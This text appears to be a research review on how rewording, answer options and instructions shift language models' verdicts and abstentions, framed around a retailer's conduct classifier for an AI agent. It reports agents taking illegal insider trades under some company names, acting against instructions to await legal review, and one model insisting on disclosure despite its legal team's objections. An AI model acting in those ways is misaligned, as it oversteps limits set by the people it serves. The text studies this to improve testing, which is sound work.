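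Gemma 3 4B had a clear leaning on nearly every statement, and the larger Gemma 3 12B on slightly more than half. Qwen3 4B had a clear leaning on 54% to 68% of statements, depending on the type of wording, and Qwen3 14B on 40% to 56%. The larger models also reversed their stance less often when the wording changed. But Huang and colleagues counted reversals only where both wordings had produced a clear leaning, so they did not count a move from agreement to neutral, which resembles a move from "permitted" to "no ruling". A lack of clear leaning also only roughly matches abstention, since it covers both a steady 4 and a mixture of 2s and 6s.

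### Agents facing a dilemma

Libert and colleagues tested whether rewording changes what agents do. In their first scenario, an agent finds a leak at an industrial site. It is under instructions to wait for a legal review, but an engineer urges it to intervene. The harm rises over five levels, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. In the second, a support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has declined one because of the cost. The price rises from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. In the third, a user asks a financial company's agent a direct question about the company's data policy. Under the agent's instructions, sending a link is the preferred response. The data become more sensitive at each level.

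The table gives each model's largest spread, the gap between the highest and lowest rates of action across paraphrases at a single level. It also gives a score for each scenario, where 1 is best. The score combines stability, monotonicity, decisiveness and a test of whether the agent changes course when new information makes one option better for everyone and explicitly permitted.

| Model | Largest spread (points) | Chemical leak | Data policy | Upgrade |
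|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.1 | 86 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 | 73 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 55 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 46 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

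At one level of one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 thus almost never acted under one paraphrase and almost always acted under another. These are worst cases, each the largest of 15 spreads, so the typical effect is smaller. But chance cannot explain them, because with 100 draws per paraphrase and no effect of wording, even the largest of 15 spreads would seldom exceed 25 points.

A model's steadiness in one scenario did little to predict its steadiness in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 in the leak scenario and 0.21 in the data-policy scenario. In the data-policy scenario, six of the nine models acted on roughly half of the draws, so the same prompt produced opposite decisions. If a retailer tests a classifier only on questions about suppliers, the results may not show how steady it would be on questions about pay.

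Claude Sonnet 4.6 was very consistent in the data scenario, disclosing the details at every level. It still insisted on disclosure after the legal team had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. A classifier that never changed its verdict on the supplier might likewise be ignoring the court's decision in the near-variant.

The agents could only act or hold back. In the leak scenario, holding back leaves the decision to someone with authority, which is close to "no ruling". In the upgrade scenario, it means not making the recommendation, which is itself a decision. The results therefore show how far wording can shift an agent between acting and holding back, but not how often it would shift an agent into or out of explicit abstention.

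### Which kinds of rewording matter

The paraphrases in these scenarios changed many things at once, so they cannot show which change mattered. Other experiments change one feature at a time. As an illustration, here is how the supplier question might look after each type of change:

| Change | Reworded question | Should the verdict stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Many people on social media allege that our vendor doesn't pay its taxes. May I stop using the vendor? | Yes |
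| Antonym | Many people on social media accuse our supplier of not paying its taxes. Must I keep the supplier? | "No ruling" should stay, but "yes" and "no" swap meanings |
| Agreement-seeking phrase | Many people on social media accuse our supplier of not paying its taxes. I may drop the supplier, right? | Yes |
| Stronger agreement-seeking phrase | Many people on social media accuse our supplier of not paying its taxes. You surely agree that I may drop it, don't you? | Yes |
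| Passive voice | Our supplier is being accused by many people on social media of not paying its taxes. May it be dropped? | Yes, unless the rules depend on who drops it |
| Emphasis | It is our supplier that many people on social media accuse of not paying its taxes. May I drop it? | Yes |
| Longer verb phrase | Many people on social media are making the accusation that our supplier doesn't pay its taxes. May I drop it? | Yes |
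| Name | Many people on social media accuse Norvale Foods of not paying its taxes. May I drop Norvale Foods? | Yes |

The first four rows follow the types of rewording in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*. That study used yes-or-no questions, so its models could not abstain. The models had trouble with antonyms and leaned towards "Yes" when a question sought agreement. Both problems seem to arise partly in pretraining, when a model first learns from a large body of text, and later training does not fully remove them. An agent that already plans to drop the supplier might well ask, "I may drop it, right?", and this wording could make "permitted" more likely without adding any evidence.

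Huang and colleagues also found that reversing a statement caused the most inconsistency. They added "not" or used a word with the opposite meaning, which should have made a consistent model reverse its stance. Among pairs with clear leanings, the stance failed to reverse in up to 27% of cases for Gemma 3 4B and up to 14% for Qwen3 14B. Reversal would be a useful test for a conduct classifier, because abstention is the only verdict that should stay the same. For example, if the rules don't settle whether the agent may drop the supplier, they also don't settle whether it must keep the supplier.

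Rewrites that kept the meaning had smaller effects. The next table shows the typical difference each rewrite made on the seven-point scale, calculated from the variances Huang and colleagues report. Emphasis with "it" and "what" means sentences such as "It is the certificate that organizers should be able to request" and "What organizers should be able to request is a certificate". A longer verb phrase replaces "request" with "make a request for".

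| Rewrite | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive voice | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Emphasis with "it" | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Emphasis with "what" | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Longer verb phrase | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

Repeated answers to the same wording typically differed by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, so chance does not explain the larger shifts. One point separates "neutral" from "slightly agree", and a shift of that size could turn "no ruling" into "permitted".

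To find where in the model the shift takes effect, Huang and colleagues copied the model's internal activity at the last position before the answer from its reading of the original statement into its reading of the reworded one. Copying in the middle and later layers largely restored the original answer, whether the rewording had kept the meaning or reversed it. This suggests that these layers carry the shift, though it may begin earlier.

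In an appendix, Libert and colleagues separately tested different surface changes to a published scenario in which an agent that trades stocks is tempted to use inside information. They took 300 samples per version and measured the effect of each type of change with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association with the outcome to 1 for a perfect association. Among the four models that ever made the illegal trade, changing the names of the stock, the tools, the manager and the AI system had average effects of 0.11 to 0.16. Changing the company's name and the formatting had effects of 0.20 to 0.25. Changing the wording and sentence structure had an effect above 0.53, so changing more of the text generally seems to have a greater effect.

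Averages can hide a much larger effect on one model. Llama 3.3 70B never made the insider trade under some company names and made it in 88.7% of draws under others. In a related experiment, repeated runs of 300 draws with identical text and settings differed by only 3 to 10 points. Three other models, including GPT-5, never made the trade in 27,000 reworded trials. They may have a firm rule against insider trading or have learned to recognize this published scenario.

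### Abstention on factual questions

*Same Question, Different Answers* gives the clearest figures on abstention itself. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, where their label "not attempted" marks an abstention. SimpleQA contains short questions with a single answer, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. These results for SimpleQA compare the original wording with the paraphrases:

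| Model | Abstained on original wording | Abstained on paraphrases, average | Majority label differed from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.4% | 65.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 63.6% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.7% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.5% | 54.9% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 95.7% | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.0% | 49.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 24.8% | 35.0% | 16.3% |

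Ten of the 13 models abstained more often when the wording changed, and for seven of them the rise was between about 6 and 11 points. One possible reason is that the original questions are public, so the models may have seen them in training and be more likely to answer them. Faghih and colleagues doubt that memorization is the whole explanation, because models also correctly answered some paraphrases of questions they had got wrong. On TruthfulQA, the abstention rate changed by less than 4 points for every model except the smallest. A retailer's question about its own supplier has no original wording that a model would know from training, so a general rise in abstention may not carry over to a conduct classifier.

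As with repeated draws, the overall abstention rate can stay nearly the same while many individual labels change. Qwen 3 8B abstained on 49.0% of the original questions and on 50.4% when labeled by the majority of its responses to paraphrases. Yet the label (correct, incorrect or abstention) changed on 16.3% of questions. The model was rarely correct, so changes to or from a correct answer account for only about 2 of those percentage points, and at least 14% of questions must have switched between an incorrect answer and an abstention. Roughly one in seven of the model's original abstentions became an answer.

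When paraphrasing changed whether GPT-4o answered, the change was mostly from answering to abstaining. Of the questions it answered in their original wording, it abstained on most paraphrases for between 22% and 33%. An operator who tested only the original wordings would have overestimated its coverage.

Llama 3.1 8B had one of the lowest rates of change because it hardly answered any questions. This stability was of little use, since the model answered less than 1% of the original questions correctly.

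Faghih and colleagues did not repeat identical prompts, so rounding differences may account for some of the changes. However, their labeling rule probably lowered the number of changes they counted, because such filters tend to remove borderline replies. They accepted a label only when at least three of four judge models agreed, including the two they considered stronger.

They also asked models to write several paraphrases of a question before answering it. The share of correct answers rose for six of the seven models tested, but the share of incorrect answers usually rose sharply too. GPT-3.5's abstentions fell from 51.3% to 19.4%, while its correct answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3% and its incorrect ones from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4o, in contrast, abstained more often. A change like GPT-3.5's would seriously weaken a conduct classifier whose main job is to recognize when the rules don't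 cover a case.

### When a changed verdict is correct

Some of the instability in these studies may be good reading. One of the original questions that Alhetelah and Ahmad used was whether higher education should be free for students. Its paraphrases included these two:

> Should governments eliminate tuition fees for university-level education?

> Would it be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden?

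The first wording specifies who should act and covers only tuition, while the second asks about fairness and may include rent and food. A person could reasonably say no to the first and yes to the second. Rewording the supplier question the same way would give "Would it be fair to drop the supplier?", which asks about fairness when the retailer's rules cover only what is allowed. One of the two researchers checked all 1,000 paraphrases, and they adjusted about 7%. With no second annotator, they could not measure how often another reader would have disagreed. Their figures therefore combine real instability with an unknown number of cases where the model was right to change its answer.

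The objection applies in part even to the more careful work of Faghih and colleagues. They repeated one mathematics test and kept only the paraphrases that a second, stronger model, GPT-5, also accepted. The share of questions on which the majority label differed from the original fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 Mini. For Llama 3 8B it barely changed, from 13.7% to 13.1%. Faulty paraphrases may explain a good part of the instability that remains in strong models, though the change for GPT-4.1 is only about ten questions. Faghih and colleagues did not report a similar check for factual questions, where the models could abstain.

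Changed meaning is a much less plausible explanation for the effect of a company's name on insider trading, because a name can carry associations but does not make the trade legal. The five paraphrases of the chemical leak and the other two scenarios are intermediate cases. Libert and colleagues wrote them to preserve every morally relevant feature and every number, but describe no independent check of this. Rewriting a whole scenario could more easily weaken a warning or make an instruction firmer than changing a name could.

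People who check paraphrases against the rules could also give their own verdict on each wording. If most of them change their verdict for a particular wording, that wording should go into the test as a near-variant. Wordings that lead several models to change their verdicts also deserve a closer look, although models trained on similar text may share a bias.

### Are larger models steadier?

In these experiments, wording can change an answer by more than chance would, and averages hide much of the change. The results are mixed on whether larger models are less affected. Huang and colleagues found smaller shifts in the larger model of each family, and they cite earlier work with similar results. But the larger models' answers also clustered near neutral, which left less room for shifts. When the rewrite added emphasis with "it", Gemma 3 12B was no steadier than Gemma 3 4B, relative to how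 much each model's answers varied across statements.

Averaged over all four of their test sets, Faghih and colleagues also found that larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent, and that reasoning at length before answering helped. Their detailed results are less reassuring for abstention. The table gives the share of questions on which the majority label differed from the original:

| Qwen 3 model | SimpleQA, no reasoning | SimpleQA, reasoning | TruthfulQA, no reasoning | TruthfulQA, reasoning |
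|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1% | 28.4% | 21.9% | 20.0% |
| 1.7B | 21.8% | 13.7% | 23.1% | 17.7% |
| 4B | 20.3% | 18.8% | 19.0% | 10.9% |
| 8B | 16.3% | 20.2% | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| 14B | 16.3% | 19.2% | 11.7% | 9.9% |
| 32B | 15.0% | 20.5% | 13.7% | 9.5% |

On TruthfulQA, larger models were generally more stable, and so were models with reasoning switched on. On SimpleQA, reasoning made the three largest models less stable, and with reasoning on, the 32B model changed more often than the 1.7B model. The smallest model appeared stable without reasoning only because it abstained on 90% of the questions. Even the largest Qwen models could answer few SimpleQA questions correctly, so many of their changes were between a wrong guess and an abstention. The agreement filter left somewhat different questions in each column, so small differences between columns mean little.

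Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that training methods and reasoning design matter more than size, but the developers of four of their five models had not disclosed how large the models were. Libert and colleagues found spreads above 90 points in two very capable models, while Llama 3.3 scored a perfect 1.00 on the chemical leak. These results can be consistent with the gains from size found elsewhere. A larger model is more likely to know a fact or solve a problem, and when it knows the answer, it should give the same one after the question is reworded. Knowing more doesn't help in the same way when a dilemma has two defensible answers or when the rules don't cover a supplier's case.

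## Experiments that change the answer options, the instructions or the conversation

The operator of a classifier decides which verdicts to offer, how much caution to ask for, and what to do when the answer is "no ruling". These choices can affect abstention as much as the wording of the question.

### Adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three models true-or-false questions, then asked the same questions with "Unknown" as a third option. Every question had a definite answer. On average, the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the questions, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

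The questions came from two collections of logic problems, FLD and FOLIO. Each supplied 500 questions, half with the answer "true" and half with the answer "false". Each FLD problem contains computer-generated facts and a conclusion that takes up to 20 steps to prove or disprove. In FOLIO, people wrote the premises in ordinary English. Both collections test whether a text settles a claim, which is close to what a conduct classifier does when it compares a planned action with a set of rules.

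| Test and model | Accuracy, two options | Accuracy with "Unknown" added | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLD, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| FLD, GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| FLD, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| FOLIO, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| FOLIO, GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| FOLIO, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

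The extra option also cut wrong answers from about 21% of the questions to 6%, while right answers fell from about 79% to 59.5%. Accuracy on the questions the models did answer therefore rose from 79% to 91%. The extra option lowers the total cost in Chow's rule when *c* is below about 0.42. Ling and colleagues call the effect "Abstention Inflation" and treat it as a fault, but an operator who fears wrong rulings much more than abstentions might prefer the version with the extra option.

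### "Triangular" and "Cerulean"

Changing the name of the third option made little difference. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" produced about as much abstention as "Unknown". The unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" did too, shifting the abstention rate by 2.5 points on average and at most 6.2. One model's output described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers abstention, whatever its name. Their prompts only partly support this, because when they added the option, they also changed the instruction from asking whether the claim was true or false to asking whether it was "true, false, or undetermined". They kept "undetermined" in the prompts that offered "Cerulean", so a model could infer that "Cerulean" meant "undetermined". Testing "Cerulean" with the original two-way instruction would separate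 the two explanations. Under either explanation, an operator who renames "no ruling" should not expect much to change while the instructions still describe a third possibility.

### Could the models have answered?

Ling and colleagues continued each conversation that had ended in "Unknown" to find out whether the models had abstained on questions they could solve. They told the model to pay more attention, assured it that the question could be reasoned out, and required it to choose "True" or "False". About 66% of the resulting answers were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

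If a model can answer a share *α* of questions and guesses the rest with a 50% chance of being right, its accuracy is *α* + (1 − *α*)/2. An accuracy of 66% then implies that the models could have answered about 32% of the questions they abstained on without guessing. Accuracy varied widely between models and tests. GPT-5.4-nano's abstentions on FLD make up about a third of the total, and its forced answers to those questions were 52.5% correct, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Abstaining seems to have been justified in that case. At the other extreme, one model reached 83.4% on one test.

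Some of the correct answers may have been correct for the wrong reason. In one FOLIO problem, Jack is "either a human or a phone", the other premises establish that he is human, and the claim is that he is a thing and an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that nothing in the premises made Jack an iPhone and abstained. Ling and colleagues count this reasoning as reaching the correct label, "False". But a claim that the premises fail to establish is undetermined, and the claim about Jack is false only if "either … or" rules out his being both. A model that has to choose between two labels will probably answer "False" when a claim is not established, and will be marked correct whenever the claim happens to be false. Similarly, a conduct classifier without a "no ruling" option could answer "forbidden" because it found no rule granting permission.

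The models' explanations did not help identify avoidable abstentions. In a separate follow-up, Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had found the question too difficult or whether there was too little information for anyone to answer it. The models chose insufficient information in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although all the questions were answerable. The wording may have encouraged this, since the other option required the model to say that it "gave up". Still, if a classifier reports that the retailer's rules don't cover a case, the retailer should check the rules before concluding that they have a gap.

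Ling and colleagues also used a separate program to look for the correct conclusion in the models' written reasoning. The program failed to find it in 34.4% of cases without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% with it, a much smaller change than the drop in accuracy. Ling and colleagues infer that the models often reach an answer in their reasoning and then override it. However, on the questions where models abstained, the program found the correct conclusion in 40.6% of cases and the opposite one in 37.4%, about what chance would give. They acknowledge this and rely mainly on the forced answers.

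Training seems to contribute to the effect. Ling and colleagues compared three versions of the small open model Olmo-3-7B, measuring at each layer how strongly the model favoured "Unknown" over the two definite answers. Adding the option strengthened this preference mostly in the last layers. The increase was largest in the version trained on example replies, about a third as large in the version without that training, and close to zero in a version trained only with rewards. They suggest that people who judge a model's final answer cannot tell a justified "I don't know" from an unnecessary one, so training rewards both.

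### Steady abstentions that depend on the options

Ling and colleagues took each question the model had abstained on and asked it three more times, with "Unknown" still available. The model abstained all three times on 66.1% of these questions. If a model's chance of abstaining were the same for every question in a test, equal to its average for that test, the expected figure would be 8.2%.

This rules out the possibility that the models abstain at random. It does not show whether the abstentions are justified, because a model that could not solve certain problems would also keep choosing "Unknown" for them. The evidence of inflation comes from comparing the two sets of options, so a tester who only repeated the three-option prompt would miss it. A model with a low flip rate may therefore still answer the same questions when given different options.

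For a conduct classifier, the equivalent test would use questions that the rules clearly settle, such as the near-variant in which a court has convicted the supplier. The tester would ask each question several times with all three verdicts available and several times with only "permitted" and "forbidden". The problem is present if, on any question, the classifier consistently answers "no ruling" in the first version and consistently gives the correct ruling in the second. The supplier question would not work for this test because removing "no ruling" would remove the right answer.

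Two other changes had little effect on the overall abstention rate. Moving "Unknown" between first, second and third place changed it by at most 4.1 points, and raising the temperature from 0 to 2 changed it by at most 7.4. As in earlier experiments, abstention on individual questions could have changed even where the overall rate stayed level, but Ling and colleagues do not report question-level changes for these two tests.

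### Where the effect is weaker

Adding "Unknown" as a fifth option to ordinary four-option questions in school science, medicine, general academic subjects and logical reasoning reduced accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, and no model abstained on more than 7.4% of any test. Lettered options do not explain why the effect was smaller than on the true-or-false questions, since it persisted when those answers were relabeled A, B and C. One possible reason is that the multiple-choice prompts added the option without changing the instruction to mention undetermined answers. Another is that "unknown" is a natural status for a claim that a text may or may not prove, whereas a science question nearly always has an answer. Conduct questions are more like the true-or-false logic problems, so the multiple-choice results are weak evidence that adding the option would have little effect on them.

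Abstention also rose with the number of steps a problem needed, although it could exceed 20% even on problems with one to three steps. In the Gemma 4 family, the two smaller models abstained much more after instruction tuning (further training on following requests) than before it. Most of that gap was gone in the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters. The three main models are all small, cheap versions of their families, and an operator might well choose a larger model for a classifier.

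The models could also tell the two kinds of question apart fairly well. They abstained on 85.1% of the 600 problems whose correct answer was "Unknown", compared with 34.5% of problems with a definite answer. How far an agent can trust an abstention depends on the mix of questions. If half the questions sent to a classifier with these rates had no definite answer, 71% of its abstentions would be justified. If only a tenth had no definite answer, about 22% would be justified.

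The exact numbers may not apply to the public versions of these models. Ling and colleagues accessed the models through a partner company that ran them on its own machines, and they report that the models performed very differently there than the public versions did. They had not yet found out why.

### A warning in the instructions

Changing the instructions can also change whether a model abstains, even when the answer options stay the same. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each model its own answer and asked whether to give it to a user or abstain. The standard instructions warned that some questions had no correct option and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A neutral version left this out.

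GPT-4o abstained on 72.2% of SimpleQA questions with the warning and 34.6% of the same questions without it, so its decision changed on at least 37.6% of them. Adding two sentences of caution to a conduct classifier's instructions, without changing any rule, could therefore change more verdicts than most of the rewordings in the previous section did.

Yet all four models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, on both of the tests Kumaran used and under both sets of instructions, though with the warning the difference was only 3 to 22 percentage points. With the warning, GPT-4o abstained after 84.6% of its wrong answers and 65.1% of its right ones. It gave only 28% of its answers, and about 80% of those were correct, compared with 64% of all its answers.

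The warning seems to have changed the threshold for answering, widening the "no ruling" band in Chow's rule. Measurements inside Gemma 4 31B fit that reading. Kumaran recorded the model's internal activity just after it had answered, before it received any instruction about abstaining, and trained a simple program to predict from this activity whether the model would later abstain. Given one answer that the model later withheld and one that it later gave, the program identified the withheld one 94% of the time. A similar program trained to distinguish wrong answers from right ones succeeded only 66% of the time. The model's readiness to stand by an answer was therefore largely set before it received the instructions, which may determine how much readiness is enough. That readiness was only loosely related to whether the answer was right.

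The warning contained a factual claim as well as a call for caution. On SimpleQA the claim was untrue, because Kumaran gave each question one correct answer and three wrong ones. The claim gave models a good reason to abstain more often, so some of the change is a sensible response to false information. The experiment doesn't show how much would remain if the instructions had only asked for caution. An operator who tells a classifier that "our rules leave many cases open" should make sure that this is true.

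### Stated costs of error

If a warning in words can move the threshold, stating the cost of a mistake ought to do so more precisely. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told ten models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer a penalty of *λ* points, which they varied from 0.1 to 100. A model with confidence *q* in its answer expects to score *q* − (1 − *q*)*λ*, so it should answer only if

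$$
q \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}
$$

This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1/(1 + *λ*). At a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is at least 50% confident. At 10 the threshold is 91%, and at 100 it is 99%.

On very hard expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose, and their reported confidence stayed about the same. The table shows four of the models at penalties of 10 and above. Scores are divided by 1 + *λ* to make different penalties comparable, and the last column shows what each model would have scored if it had abstained whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold.

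| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit its confidence | Actual score | Score if it had followed its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |

GPT-5-nano's average confidence was about 51%, far below the 91% needed to justify answering under even the lowest of these penalties, so it would have done best to abstain almost every time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

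The prompt may partly explain this result, because it also told the models to provide their "best answer", which may have made abstaining seem like a failure to do the task. Wang and colleagues used only 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam at each penalty, but the gap between 51% and 91% is too large for the small sample to matter. The experiment also differs from Kumaran's in that the models had to answer and decide whether to abstain in a single reply, and most of the models were different. These results therefore don't establish that models in general respond to words and ignore numbers. Still, a retailer that wrote "a wrong ruling costs us ten times as much as no ruling" into its classifier's instructions should check whether this has any effect.

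When a test varies the stated consequences of a wrong answer, failing to change the decision about whether to abstain is a fault. A retailer may reasonably want more abstentions on questions about dismissing staff than on questions about stationery. A classifier that treated both alike would appear stable in such a test.

### Disagreement among ways of inferring abstention

An operator who doesn't trust a model to abstain when it should could use other signs to infer that the model doesn't know the answer. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (EMNLP 2025), Zhao, Köksal and colleagues tested six methods for doing this on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They then altered the questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding spaces, introducing typos or shuffling the answer options, and checked whether each method still selected the same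 questions for abstention.

They measured this by overlap, the number of questions on which a method called for abstention both times divided by the number on which it did so at least once. In the earlier example of 100 questions put to a classifier twice, the two runs shared two abstentions out of eight, an overlap of 25%, though they agreed on whether to abstain for 94 questions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B when the answer options were shuffled:

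| Sign that the model doesn't know | Same decision | Overlap of abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability of the answer it gives | 93% | 44% |
| Low stated confidence | 74% | 20% |
| A trained program's reading of its internal activity | 86% | 55% |
| Choosing an added "none of the above" | 91% | 25% |
| Saying that it needs more information | 97% | 67% |
| Judging its own answer to be wrong | 68% | 52% |

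The added "none of the above" option is the closest to a "no ruling" verdict. Across three models and all the changes, decisions about whether to choose it agreed 86% to 93% of the time, but the abstentions overlapped by only 12% to 25%. If a model abstains equally often in both versions, 21% to 40% of its abstentions recur. Agreement was high because the models seldom chose the option, on perhaps 6% to 9% of the questions. The figures are unlikely to carry over directly, because these are small, older models and choosing "none of the above" both declines to answer and makes a claim about the other options.

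Putting one worked example before the question often reduced the overlap more than a typo did. For the method that asks the model whether it needs more information, the overlap fell to 2% on Mistral 7B and 5% on Llama 3.1 8B. The example ended with "No", and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models copied it. Instructions for a conduct classifier might well include an example ruling, which could discourage abstention in the same way.

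Even with the same model, questions and prompt, two methods could also reach the same decision on as few as 7% of the questions, mainly because some methods called for abstention far more often than others. Larger models did not reliably improve consistency, and some methods were less consistent on a model with 70 billion parameters than on models with 1 or 3 billion. Replacing one method with another could therefore change most of the classifier's abstentions, even if the model and the rules stayed the same.

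### Challenges after the verdict

An agent that gets "no ruling" on the supplier question might reply "Are you sure?" An agent written to expect a yes or a no might instead reply "You must choose permitted or forbidden." Neither reply adds a fact about the supplier, so the verdict should not change.

Ling and colleagues forced answers with a follow-up message that left no room to abstain, so their experiment can't show how many abstentions would have survived a simple "Are you sure?" When asked for a reason instead, the same models defended nearly every abstention by calling the question unanswerable. A model's position after abstaining therefore depends a good deal on the next message. Insisting on an answer will sometimes bring out something the model had worked out if the question has a definite answer, but any ruling it brings out will be wrong if the rules leave the matter open, as they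 do for the supplier.

Pressure can also make a model abstain. In the capitulation study mentioned earlier, models sometimes withdrew an answer without offering another, and how often they appeared to do this varied greatly with the wording of the pushback. If an agent double-checks a ruling of "permitted", the wording of its check could therefore lead the model to withdraw a correct ruling.

A test of such challenges needs a baseline, because some abstentions disappear when the model is asked the same question again. The three redraws by Ling and colleagues imply that between 11% and 34% of abstentions would not recur in a single new draw. If "Are you sure?" turned 30% of abstentions into rulings, chance might account for most of that. A tester could challenge the classifier on one group of questions and repeat a second group in a new session. The tester could also repeat a third group within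 the same conversation, since a model that can see its earlier verdict may be more likely to give it again.

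## Experiments on legal and regulatory text

A conduct classifier has to decide whether a set of rules settles a case. In experiments on statutes, regulations and contracts, models do much the same task with texts whose ambiguities cause real disputes.

The distinction in legal theory between rules and standards helps explain where the hard cases come from. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before anyone acts, but a standard gets its content only when someone judges particular conduct. A retailer that lets its agent drop any supplier convicted by a court has written a rule. If it instead forbids dealing with suppliers that use "unfair" labour practices, it has written a standard, and someone still has to decide whether two days' notice of shifts is unfair.

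### Which conditions need judgment?

In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether models can tell which parts of a rule can be decided by a fixed procedure. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" requires interpretation. Rhodes calls a condition decidable if a fixed procedure, applied to stated facts, gives the exact answer without interpretation, and classifies all other conditions as needing judgment.

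A model over-claims if it labels "material" as checkable. The resulting program might approve every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody would notice that it had never assessed materiality. Sending the deadline to a judge is under-claiming, which wastes money but is easy to spot.

The label "judgment" resembles "no ruling" in that both pass a question on, but some conditions that need judgment have obvious answers, and a checkable rule may not cover the case at hand, as with the accusations against the supplier. Rhodes also forbade hedging, so the models could not say they were unsure. His results are therefore indirect evidence about abstention.

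He used 832 conditions:

- 175 from the EU's AI Act
- 56 from guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms
- 73 from the rules of a working credit agent
- 328 that were synthetic, with known answers
- 200 clear cases from two existing test sets

Four models labelled every condition at temperature 0. With several versions of the instructions and many rewordings, this produced about 22,000 labels.

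Cohen's kappa between pairs of models was 0.92 to 0.99 on the clear cases, but 0.20 to 0.50 on the AI Act and FINRA conditions. The four models did not all give the same label on 65% of the AI Act conditions, 52% of the FINRA conditions and 33% of the credit agent's rules. The next table shows how each model erred. Some of its figures are calculated from the precision and coverage that Rhodes reports.

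| Model | Over-claimed, regulatory text | Under-claimed, regulatory text | Over-claimed, credit agent's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

The low kappas seem to reflect different thresholds for calling a condition checkable rather than random labelling. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 regulatory conditions checkable, and Llama called 145 checkable, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. They agreed on 53% of the conditions, and kappa was 0.20, when the highest value possible with such different totals was about 0.23. The two models seem to have ranked the conditions in a similar order, much like two classifiers that apply Chow's rule with different penalties for abstaining.

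An operator who chose the most cautious of the four models on regulatory text would pick GPT-4o, which over-claimed most on the credit agent's rules. Rhodes suggests that those rules look mechanical because they name data fields such as "customer_consent_logged". Only 24 of the agent's rules needed judgment, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but all four models over-claimed more on these rules than on regulatory text.

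### Rewording the same condition

Rhodes also tested whether each model kept its own label when the wording changed. A separate model wrote paraphrases and checked their meaning. In a second test, fixed templates surrounded the condition with neutral text, so no model could have altered its meaning. Rhodes classed conditions as borderline if the four models had disagreed on them, and used those on which all four had agreed as controls.

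| Model | Paraphrases, borderline | Paraphrases, controls | Templates, borderline | Templates, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 28% | 6% | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 8% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25% | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 10% | 20% | 27% |

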